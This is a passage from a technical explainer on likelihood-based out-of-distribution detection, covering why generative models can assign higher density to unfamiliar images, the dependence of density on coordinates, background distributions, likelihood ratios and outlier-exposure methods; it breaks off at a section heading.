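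A flow's log density is the sum of two terms, the log density under the simple Gaussian and the log of the volume change. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the first and much higher on the second, so the volume term seemed responsible. But a flow whose volume change was the same for every image still gave the house numbers a higher density. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference, and the house numbers had the higher density throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

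For the constant-volume flow, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference between the two datasets' average log densities. Under this approximation, if the datasets have about the same mean, the one with less variance has the higher average log density, whatever the flow's weights. SVHN, the house-number dataset, has less variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1, summed over pixel positions), and they describe it as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As this account predicts, the likelihood of both datasets rose when they moved pixel values towards mid-grey. The approximation is crude, as they admit, because it holds only close to the shared mean.

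*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) traces the effect to entropy. If q is the distribution of the test images and p is the model, then

E_q[ −log p(x) ] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the test images and KL(q ‖ p) measures how badly the model fits them. A poor fit costs likelihood, but images with little entropy start with an advantage. The table allows a rough estimate of both. A flow trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits per dimension for them, so their entropy is at most that. The CIFAR-10 flow needs 2.389, so its misfit is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 flow therefore does fit house numbers much worse than a flow trained on them. The likelihood hides this because house numbers are so much simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles.

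### Typical sets

One explanation is that the model's densities may be correct, but high density is the wrong test of whether an input is familiar. In many dimensions, the points with the highest density can lie where almost no samples fall. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates is highest at the origin, where it is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at an ordinary sample. Yet practically every sample lies at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from the origin, because there is so much more volume at that distance.

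Information theory describes where the samples fall with the typical set. For N independent draws from a density p with entropy H, it contains the sequences for which

| −(1/N) Σ_n log p(x_n) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. With a single input, N = 1, a typicality test asks whether −log p(x) is close to its average value, and flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a test of this kind for batches of inputs, and Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, built another outlier test on the observation that a model's typical set and its high-density region may not coincide.

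Such a test catches images of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 flow because their likelihoods are too high, but it misses any unfamiliar input with an average likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the point with first coordinate 55.4 and all others zero passes because it lies at the typical distance from the origin, even though its first coordinate is 55 standard deviations from the mean.

The typicality explanation of the CIFAR-10 result also requires a strong assumption. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 images must give house numbers a high density, and the only reason none appear in samples must be that they occupy so little volume. Nobody can check this directly because the true density is unknown.

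### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked instead at how a flow arrives at its likelihood. Many image flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, x_a, unchanged and transforms the rest, x_b, as

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

where a small network computes s and t from x_a. The log of the volume change is the sum of the values in s, so training rewards large values. But a large s also magnifies whatever is left of x_b + t(x_a), and large outputs have a low density under the final Gaussian. Both terms can be high only if −t(x_a) is an accurate prediction of x_b. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the hidden pixels are easy to predict from the visible ones.

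The usual layers hide pixels in a chequerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and copying them predicts it well in almost any picture. Suppose that a model has learned only that adjacent pixel values differ by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 20. A blank image then has the highest density. The log density of a photograph with this much variation is lower by an average of 0.72 bits per value, and that of a smoother picture with half the variation is lower by 0.18 bits. Over 3,072 values, the smoother picture's log density is about 1,660 bits higher than the photograph's.

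Kirichenko and colleagues also hid half of the image, so that neighbouring pixels were of little use in predicting most of the hidden part. Training on clothing can't teach a flow to predict the top half of a handwritten digit from the bottom half, yet from the second layer on, the flow predicted the missing half almost perfectly. It could do this because the first layer had encoded the top half into the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

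They then made both shortcuts harder to use by adding a narrow bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 numbers to the networks that compute s and t. On Fashion-MNIST this reversed the ranking, and clothing scored higher than digits. With CelebA portraits the gap shrank, but house numbers still scored slightly higher. These results are good evidence that the shortcuts contribute to the problem, though restricting them did not fully solve it.

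Maximum-likelihood training doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar images get a lower density than familiar ones, because its objective depends only on the density at the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite list of unfamiliar images, another density exists that agrees with the first at every training image and is as high as one likes at the unfamiliar ones. They construct it by moving the probability outside tiny balls around the training images into tiny balls around the unfamiliar images. Both densities have the same training loss, so which of them a flow learns depends on the inductive biases of its architecture and training procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that flows have the capacity to separate the datasets, by training them to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another.

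The experiment most relevant to feature density fitted flows to features instead of pixels, using 1,792 features per image from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Flows fitted to the features of house numbers or of portraits reached an AUROC close to 1 against the other datasets. The flow fitted to CIFAR-10 features correctly gave house numbers a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC was only 0.73. The improvement over pixels probably comes from what the features represent rather than how many there are, since 1,792 is not much smaller than the 3,072 pixel values per image.

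The reversal may also occur mostly with images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows gave familiar data a higher likelihood than unfamiliar data on tables of measurements, where each column already means something. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why the effect is rare in such data.

### Error in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the problem to errors in the models' density estimates. They write that one would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. If the supports of the two distributions (the sets of inputs they can produce) don't overlap, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every house number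 and positive at every CIFAR-10 image. Thresholding the true density would then give an AUROC of 1, so a model that assigns higher density to house numbers must have estimated the density incorrectly.

They add that overlapping supports would have odd consequences. No detector could be perfect, since some inputs could have come from either source. A wrong density could also detect unfamiliar inputs better than the true one, so better density estimation need not improve detection. As an example, they divide the true density by the density of the unfamiliar inputs. They also report an experiment in which a partly trained model detected unfamiliar inputs better than the true density did.

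Error in the fitted density can give an unfamiliar input a higher density than a familiar one. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simple example in which a single Gaussian fitted to one-dimensional data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its likelihood is highest at 0, even though 0 is highly atypical of the data. This would happen if the data formed two tight clusters at −1 and 1, where the fitted density is 0.24, compared with 0.40 in the empty middle. DDU and the Mahalanobis score run the same risk because they use one Gaussian per class. If a class contains two kinds of image, such as front and side views of a car, an input whose features fall between the two groups gets a higher density than either group.

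### Low-dimensional structure

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a very high density but never generates them. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is possible because a region can have a very high density and almost no probability if it is thin enough.

Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar component spreads over a plane, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a small ε in the third. The unfamiliar component spreads along a line, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and has a small weight δ. The unfamiliar component has the higher peak density whenever ε is less than about σδ. If σ = 1, δ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.00001, the model generates an unfamiliar point only once in 10,000 draws, but the density at the centre of the unfamiliar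 component is ten times as high as at the centre of the familiar one.

This also explains why only simpler images cause the reversal. Images from a simple source vary in fewer directions, so they fill a thinner region, and a model can give that region a high density but almost no total probability. If the model gave a high density to a more varied set of images, their total probability would also be high, and it would generate them.

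Kamkari and colleagues confirmed the reversal on many pairs of datasets and extended it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A flow trained on clothing even gave its own generated samples notably lower likelihoods than handwritten digits. They then used the explanation to build a detector. It estimates the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the model's distribution extends around an input, and accepts the input only if both this number and the likelihood are high. The detector matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same kinds of model, which supports the explanation.

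Their account does not explain why the thin region contains house numbers in particular, and for that they rely on Kirichenko and colleagues' findings about local pixel patterns. These two explanations are compatible with Zhang and colleagues'. On the combined account, the model's density is wrong, its architecture pushes the error towards smooth images, and training does not remove the error because it involves so little probability. Typical sets remain useful as a test, but they are the weakest explanation of the original result, because that explanation requires house numbers to have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution.

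### Likelihood detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat the problem as open. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the reversal in Glow is most pronounced when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones, and that partly trained models usually detect unfamiliar inputs better than fully trained ones. Kim's *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) addresses the unexpectedly high likelihoods that flows often give unfamiliar inputs. The method compares each input with a memory bank of familiar examples and adds more noise the less the input resembles them, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs still ranked above unfamiliar ones when the flow received only noise in place of the image, which suggests that the detection comes mostly from the comparison with the memory bank.

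*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) likewise describes the reversal as a limit on the reliability of likelihood scores. It lists four families of correction, all of which change the score but keep the density model: likelihood ratios, a criterion that combines several models, adjustments for image complexity, and a score called likelihood regret.

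### What if the density were perfect?

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the exact density would not solve the problem, although most of these explanations suggest that a better density model would. They start from the fact that an input is only one way of recording an object. The same photograph can be stored as a grid of pixel values, a JPEG file or an encrypted file, and all three contain the same information because each can be converted into the others. If the pictured object is an anomaly, it is an anomaly in every format.

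From this, Le Lan and Dinh conclude that an anomaly detector with unlimited data and model capacity should flag the same inputs after any continuous, invertible change of representation. Classification already works this way. If c is the best classifier for x, then the best classifier for z = f(x) converts z back to x and applies c. Le Lan and Dinh don't dispute that the choice of representation can help or hinder learning when data is limited.

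Density violates the principle, because it falls wherever f stretches space. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact effect:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant is the factor by which f changes volume near x. As with PostNet's rescaled features, this factor can change the ranking of inputs by density only if it varies with x.

A one-dimensional example is enough to show this. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that values near 1 are the most common. We could instead record x² or x⁴, which are both continuous and invertible functions of x on this interval.

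| Coordinate | Density | At x = 0.1 | At x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 2x / 2x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 2x / 4x³ = 1/(2x²) | 50 | 0.62 |

If x has density 2x between 0 and 1, the point x = 0.9 is nine times as dense as x = 0.1. When the same data are expressed as x², the two points have equal density, and when they are expressed as x⁴, x = 0.1 is about eighty times as dense as x = 0.9. A detector that flags the 5% of data with the lowest density would flag values of x below 0.22 if it used x, and above 0.97 if it used x⁴. If it used x², it would have no basis for choosing, because the density is the same everywhere. All three densities are exact, so more data could not determine which detector is right.

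Changing the coordinate doesn't change the probability of a region. In every row, a value between 0.05 and 0.15 has probability 0.02, and one between 0.85 and 0.95 has probability 0.18. But average density is probability divided by width, and the first interval is 0.1 wide in x and only 0.0005 wide in x⁴, so its average density is much higher in x⁴. One could compare probabilities instead, but that requires choosing the regions, which Le Lan and Dinh count as prior knowledge about what matters.

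### From a flat density to any density

The map x² replaces x with the probability of drawing a smaller value, and a map of this kind always produces a uniform distribution. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement extends this to several dimensions by replacing the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, the result is uniform on a cube. Every input then has density 1 and log density 0. A density threshold cannot distinguish between inputs, and a typicality test passes all of them because the entropy is also 0.

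Le Lan and Dinh's first proposition goes further. Choose any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. There is then a continuous, invertible map f under which the density at f(x) is exactly s(x). The proof changes only the last coordinate:

z_D = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

The other coordinates stay the same, so the volume factor is the derivative of z_D with respect to x_D, which is p(x)/s(x). Dividing p(x) by this factor leaves s(x). In one dimension, choosing s(x) = 1/(2x²) makes z the integral of 4t³, which is x⁴.

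With this freedom, one can make a detector fail completely. For example, one can set s to 0.1 inside a ball of ordinary inputs that contains less than half of the probability, and to about 1 everywhere else. A suitable density threshold then flags the ordinary inputs in the ball and accepts every anomaly, as does the single-input typicality test. There is also a map that gives the true anomalies the lowest scores, but constructing it requires already knowing which inputs are anomalous.

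It might seem that fixing the overall distribution in advance would remove this freedom. Many methods train a network so that its features follow a standard Gaussian, for example. The second proposition rules this out for two or more dimensions. For any two points inside the region, there is a continuous, invertible map that exchanges their densities and leaves the distribution as a whole exactly as it was. The proof has four steps:

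1. Map the distribution to a uniform one on a cube, as above.
2. Stretch the cube linearly, so that a ball around the midpoint of the two points contains both and fits inside.
3. Rotate the inside of the ball by an angle that depends on the distance from its centre. The two points, which are equally far from the centre, turn by half a circle and change places. At the ball's surface the angle has fallen to zero, so nothing outside moves. Rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform.
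4. Undo the first two maps.

An invertible change of coordinates can swap the centre of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, where the density is 0.16, with the point (4,0), where it is 0.00005. The data still follow a standard Gaussian afterwards, so a test of the distribution's shape can't detect the change. Unusual inputs may therefore lie near the centre even when the features are Gaussian.

### White, grey and black pixels

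Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that needs no unusual coordinates. They generate coloured pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, from three sources. Almost all pixels are near-black, spread evenly over values from 0 to 10. About one in 1,001 is white, with values from 255 to 256, and one in 10,000 is a dark grey, with values from 10 to 11. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.)

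| Source | Share of pixels | Volume | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 99.89% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| White | 0.10% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Dark grey | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |

An image of 15,625 such pixels looks like a dark square with about sixteen white specks, and a person would call the specks the anomalies. The exact density is the same for white and near-black pixels. Near-black pixels are a thousand times as common, but they are spread over a thousand times the volume. Only the one or two dark grey pixels have a low density, and they are hard to see.

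This example is less damaging than it first looks, because dark grey really is the rarest of the three colours and a detector that looks for rare colours would be right to flag it. The tie between black and white is stronger evidence, because it shows that density measures frequency only relative to a notion of volume, the base measure. Here the base measure treats a step from 0 to 1 as equal to a step from 254 to 255. The image format's designers chose that scale, probably without anomaly detection in mind. Le Lan and Dinh point to similar choices earlier in the process, such as how manufacturers tune camera sensors and how dataset builders shrink photographs.

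The choice of coordinates can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in PixelCNNs. The change-of-variables formula applies to continuous inputs, but a PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabeling those values doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete inputs, but they argue that a similar choice remains, since someone decides which inputs count as the same value.

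### Are learned features arbitrary coordinates?

A defender of feature density can object that the propositions prove only that some coordinates mislead a detector, not that networks learn such coordinates when trained for a task. Kirichenko and colleagues' results with features, and DDU's AUROC of 0.999 on clothing, suggest that learned coordinates are often much better than pixels.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that their construction works on good features too. Suppose a representation has few dimensions, contains only information relevant to the task, and gives each meaningful property its own axis. One can still stretch and compress each axis separately. The features keep their meaning and lose no information, but their densities change. So even when the features are meaningful, we need some further reason to trust the volumes in the feature space.

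Classification training supplies only part of that reason. Because the last layer of a softmax classifier is linear, training can't warp the directions that layer uses without affecting the predictions, but it can warp the other directions freely. In the two-class example with means (0,0) and (4,0), the second coordinate y doesn't affect the class probabilities. Suppose the network outputs Φ(y) in its place, where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. This S-shaped curve closely resembles the sigmoid, a common activation function, so the change is hardly adversarial. The predictions stay the same, but the new coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, so the points that were at (2,0) and (2,6) now have the same true density. Before the change, the density at (2,6) was 65 million times lower than at (2,0). Gaussians refitted to the new features would still rank (2,6) lower, but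 only by a factor of about 4.5.

Constraints that preserve distances limit how much a change of features can reorder densities. The slope of Φ at 6 is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, so a useful lower bound on stretching would rule out Φ as a change of features. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires the change to stretch distances by at least A and at most B. In m dimensions, volumes then change by factors between A^m and B^m, so the density of one point relative to another can change by a factor of at most (B/A)^m. This limit is 64 for six features with B/A = 2, but about 10²¹ for 512 features even with B/A = 1.1. The constraint therefore protects the ranking well when there are few features, but guarantees almost nothing about it when there are hundreds.

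### Inputs outside the support

Zhang and colleagues' argument about supports raises a different objection. If the true density at an input is zero, it remains zero when divided by a volume factor. In the one-dimensional case, x = 1.5 lies outside the interval from 0 to 1, so its density is 0 whether one records x, x² or x⁴. Inputs that the training distribution could never produce therefore have zero density in every coordinate system, and one could detect them all with a perfect density. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, and cite Le Lan and Dinh for the view that OOD detection would otherwise be ill-posed.

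Le Lan and Dinh assume instead that the density is positive everywhere, for three reasons. First, deep density models in practice spread some probability over the whole input space. Second, adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 makes its density positive at every possible image, including SVHN's house numbers. Third, a dataset may contain a few anomalies, so an anomaly need not be impossible under the training distribution. They accept that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN may be disjoint, but they distrust intuition on this question because it has already proved unreliable about density in high dimensions.

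The point about noise is formally correct but weak in one dimension. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 blurs the interval from 0 to 1, the density at 1.5 is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. To raise it to an ordinary level, a change of coordinates would have to compress the space around that point by a factor of about 10⁵⁴⁵, which no reasonable choice of measurement would involve. With 3,072 pixel values, however, compressing each by a factor of 1.5 has the same effect. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Zhang and colleagues' premise is the more natural one, and their diagnosis of model error is convincing. The diagnosis applies less well to a mild anomaly, such as an unusual breed of dog, which the training distribution could occasionally produce.

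Even where the objection is right, it helps little with feature density. Two sets of images can be disjoint while their features overlap, as when LeNet mapped clothing onto the features of digits. Even a perfect feature density is then high for some of the clothing. The Gaussians in DDU and the usual normalising flows are also positive everywhere, so a detector never gets a density of exactly zero. It has to compare small positive densities, which depend on the choice of coordinates.

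A feature-density score depends on both how often training examples fall near an input and how the network scales volume there. Changing the layer, the activation function or the scaling of feature vectors can change this volume factor even when the data stay the same. An AUROC on one pair of datasets tests only one such combination, so a good result supports using that network's features to detect that kind of unfamiliar input, not using density in general. A ratio of two densities would not depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same volume factor, but it would require specifying the second density.

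## What does a density threshold assume about the inputs that may arrive?

Thresholding the training density alone still assumes a second density, one for the unfamiliar inputs, but leaves it unstated. This is because a low training density is evidence that an input is OOD only if some other source would produce that input more often than the training distribution would.

### Bayes' rule for OOD inputs

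Suppose that a fraction r of all arriving inputs are OOD. Let p be the density of familiar inputs and q the density of OOD inputs, called the background distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD is

P(OOD | x) = r q(x) / ( r q(x) + (1 − r) p(x) )

For example, if the familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a new input at x = 3 has a density of 0.0044. Only about 3 in 1,000 familiar inputs lie at least that far from zero.

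| Background distribution | q(3) | Base rate r | Probability that x = 3 is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Uniform from −100 to 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The training density is the same in every row, so no amount of familiar data could tell us which row is right.

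To flag every input whose OOD probability exceeds t, a detector must flag x when

p(x) < q(x) · r(1 − t) / ( (1 − r) t )

The right-hand side is a fixed number only if q is constant, so using a fixed threshold on p is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with a uniform background. If the background runs from −10 to 10 and t = 0.5, the rule flags inputs beyond ±3.65 at a base rate of 0.01 and beyond ±2.92 at a base rate of 0.1.

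*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) credits this result to Bishop. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), he tested his novelty measure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

People rarely derive the threshold from r. DDU's threshold, for instance, accepts about 99% of training examples. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector that catches every OOD input and wrongly flags 1% of familiar inputs raises about ten false alarms for each true one. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

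### When is a density threshold the best rule?

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that when p and q are known, thresholding the ratio q(x)/p(x) catches the most OOD inputs at any given false-alarm rate, so it also has the highest AUROC. Järve and colleagues point out that if q is uniform, ranking inputs by low p is the same as ranking them by this ratio, so no detector can do better.

A uniform background makes low density the best score, but it isn't necessary. Low density is also best whenever inputs with equal p have equal q, and q/p rises as p falls. For example, if the familiar inputs are standard normal and the OOD inputs are normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3, low density is the best score, with an AUROC of 0.80.

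Low density can do worse than chance as a score when the OOD inputs are more concentrated than the familiar ones. *FLatS* (2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, gives an example where p is the density of familiar inputs and q is the density of the background, or OOD, inputs. The ratio q/p is 10 at x = 0 and practically zero at x = 1, although p is higher at 0 than at 1. These ratios result if p is a standard normal and q is a normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. Low density then has an AUROC of only 0.06, and reversing the score would raise it to 0.94. The house numbers that "sit inside" CIFAR-10 show the same pattern.

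An image drawn from a uniform background has random pixel values and looks like television static. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that the exact density ranks images in the same order as an ideal classifier trained to tell familiar images from this noise. It is hard to see why that classifier would be good at telling familiar images from photographs of other things.

The bits per dimension from Nalisnick and colleagues show how poorly this background fits. Under uniform noise, each pixel value takes 8 bits because it has 256 equally likely levels. The CIFAR-10 flow needed 2.389 bits for house numbers and 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 values, a house number is therefore about 10⁵¹⁸⁹ times as probable under the flow as under the noise, and a CIFAR-10 image about 10⁴¹⁹⁵ times, averaging on a log scale. With any realistic base rate, applying Bayes' rule would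 classify both as familiar with near certainty, because a house number looks more like a CIFAR-10 photograph than like static.

The assumption may be more reasonable for features. Järve and colleagues tested this by fitting a diffusion model to the features of ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers and computing its likelihoods. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.87 on similar datasets and 0.92 on dissimilar ones, close to the best methods they compared it with, which scored 0.91 and 0.93. With 200 ImageNet classes, it fell to 0.52 and 0.64, below the 0.71 and 0.77 of a single Gaussian. They suspect that the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. That seems likely, but we can't tell from AUROC alone whether the density estimate or the implied background is the problem.

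Sun and colleagues assume that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed over a region that ends exactly where their nearest-neighbour rule starts accepting inputs. Their optimality proof therefore shows that the rule is right if OOD inputs never fall in the region it accepts.

### Why is "uniform" not neutral?

Under the principle of indifference, we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour one over another. This supports a uniform background for someone who knows nothing about the OOD inputs, but the principle leads to different distributions when the same possibilities are described differently.

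In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But if we know nothing else about the factory, we have no reason to prefer length to the area of a face, which goes up to 4 cm², or to volume, which goes up to 8 cm³. A cube with a side of 1 cm has a face of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³, so the probability is 1/4 if we treat all areas as equally likely and 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely.

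The physicist Edwin Jaynes had already proposed a solution in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), which discusses an older puzzle about random chords of a circle. He argued that the answer to a problem shouldn't depend on anything its statement leaves open, such as the unit of length. If we know nothing about a length L, not even its scale, this principle gives a density proportional to 1/L. Every doubling in length then has the same probability, and the density has the same form for area and volume.

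For the cubes, this solution is incomplete. Lengths from 1 to 2 cm get the same probability as those from 0.5 to 1 cm, from 0.25 to 0.5 cm, and so on without end, so the total is infinite unless we add a smallest size. Calculating from lengths or volumes then gives the same answer, but that answer depends on the smallest size, which the problem doesn't specify. The probability of a side of at most 1 cm is 0.77 if the smallest side is 0.1 cm, and 0.91 if it is 0.001 cm.

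Images are harder still, because countless distributions over them would remain possible even if we required a mirror image and a slightly brighter copy to be as probable as the original. Feature space has no obvious symmetries, because training produced its coordinates.

### Why the ratio doesn't depend on coordinates

For an invertible map f, the volume factor cancels from the ratio:

p_Z(f(x)) / q_Z(f(x)) = ( p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x| ) / ( q(x) / |det ∂f/∂x| ) = p(x) / q(x)

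Suppose we record x³ instead of x in the normal example. At x = 3, cubing stretches lengths by a factor of 27, so p falls from 0.0044 to 0.00016 and q from 0.05 to 0.0019. With a base rate of 0.01, the OOD probability is still 0.10. But if we instead assume a background that is uniform in x³, from −1,000 to 1,000, the probability is 0.03, even though this background covers the same inputs as the original one.

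Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios partly because a ratio makes the assumption about anomalies explicit, though someone still has to guess how the anomalies are distributed.

Järve and colleagues suggest that it may always be possible to transform the space so that the OOD inputs become uniform. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does this if q is positive throughout a convex region. In the new coordinates q equals 1, so the density of the familiar inputs equals the old ratio p/q. Choosing coordinates for a density threshold is therefore equivalent to choosing a background for a ratio. In the earlier example with density 2x, thresholding the density of x⁴ amounts to assuming a background of 4x³ for x, which puts most OOD inputs near 1.

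The cancellation requires an invertible map, so a ratio of feature densities cannot undo feature collapse.

### Building a background model

Andi Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argues that the likelihood ratio is the principled method rather than a repair for density scores. He considers it a mistake to believe that p(x) should be lower on OOD data. He also argues that successful methods differ mainly in how they construct the second dataset.

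Ren and colleagues' (2019) Likelihood Ratios method randomly alters the training inputs, trains a second generative model q on the altered copies, and scores inputs by log p(x) − log q(x), where p is the model trained on the original inputs. The alterations are meant to destroy the content but preserve general statistics, such as how similar neighbouring pixels are. If both models give smooth images a high likelihood for the same reason, the subtraction cancels that advantage, and the score reflects what only p has learned.

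Taken literally, this background assumes that OOD inputs are damaged training inputs. But a model trained on pictures of animals may receive pictures of house numbers, so the method relies on the damaged copies sharing the relevant statistics with the OOD inputs. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods using altered inputs as outliers fail on some OOD datasets.

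Serrà and colleagues (2020) instead use a general-purpose image compressor. A lossless compressor that stores an image in L(x) bits implies a background of roughly 2^(−L(x)), because shorter files correspond to more probable images. The log ratio is then

log₂ p(x) + L(x)

which is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with the compressor. Suppose that the compressor needs 3.0 bits per pixel value for a house number and 4.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The CIFAR-10 flow needs 2.389 and 3.464, so it saves 0.61 bits per value on the house number and 1.04 on the photograph. The photograph now correctly scores as more familiar.

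This approach assumes that OOD images follow the distribution implied by the compressor's code, in which simple images are more common than complex ones. A format that stores every pixel value in 8 bits would restore the assumption of a uniform background distribution. A compressor that exploits smoothness can correct for simplicity, but it contains no information about which objects are likely to appear.

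How well these methods appear to work depends on what they are compared with. Zhang and colleagues describe both methods as successful on benchmarks where plain likelihood had often done worse than chance. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared likelihood ratios with classifiers trained to separate the same two sets of images. The two approaches performed similarly, and both did poorly compared with methods that also use class labels.

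Text detectors can use much broader backgrounds. *FLatS* uses a public text corpus to represent OOD text and compares inputs with it in feature space. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses a general language model as the background for a version of the same model fine-tuned on the familiar text. The general model is probably a better guess at unfamiliar text than uniform noise, since it was trained on a wide range of text that people write. It is less suitable if the unfamiliar inputs are corrupted files or text in a format absent from its training data.

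### Training on example outliers

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, represents the background with a large collection of real images. The classifier trains on familiar images with their labels and on outlier images with a target of equal probability for every class. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives the predictions of a perfectly trained network with K classes:

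p(y | x) = p(in | x) · p(y | x, in) + (1 − p(in | x)) / K

Here p(in | x) is one minus the OOD probability from Bayes' rule, with the outlier collection as the background. The term p(y | x, in) is the class probability for a familiar input.

The usual score is the largest class probability, which mixes unfamiliarity with ambiguity. Suppose there are ten classes, and an ambiguous image is 90% likely to be familiar. If its best class has a probability of 0.6 when it is familiar, the image scores 0.55. A clear image that is only 60% likely to be familiar scores 0.64, so the detector would flag the ambiguous image first.

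A simpler alternative is to train a network only to tell familiar images from outliers. Its ideal output is p(in | x), so it estimates p/q, the ratio of the familiar density to the outlier density, without modelling either one. Users can change the assumed base rate of outliers after training. For example, if the network was trained on equal numbers of each and outputs 0.9, then p/q is 9. If 1% of inputs are outliers, the probability that this input is OOD is about 0.001.

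*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, compared these approaches using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and images from OpenImages as training outliers. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each method mistook for familiar ones when it accepted 95% of familiar images. A random detector would score 95%.

| Method | House numbers | Celebrity portraits | CIFAR-100 |
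|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 47.9 | 76.0 | 60.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 9.6 | 0.5 | 54.1 |
| Separate familiar-or-outlier network | 6.2 | 8.7 | 83.8 |
| The same, sharing its layers with a classifier | 4.7 | 0.9 | 77.5 |
| The shared network's output multiplied by its largest class probability | 8.6 | 1.8 | 58.8 |

The outliers helped greatly with house numbers and portraits but little with CIFAR-100. Both networks that only separated familiar images from outliers did worse on CIFAR-100 than the ordinary classifier. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of tiny images. A network can separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages by how the images were shrunk and stored, and CIFAR-100 shares those traits with CIFAR-10.

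Multiplying by the largest class probability recovered most of the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this product when the kind of OOD input is unknown, because it depends less on the choice of outliers. They note that p(in | x) is undefined for inputs that neither source could produce. The network still outputs a number for such inputs, but even perfect training would not determine that number.

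### Learning the background from arriving inputs

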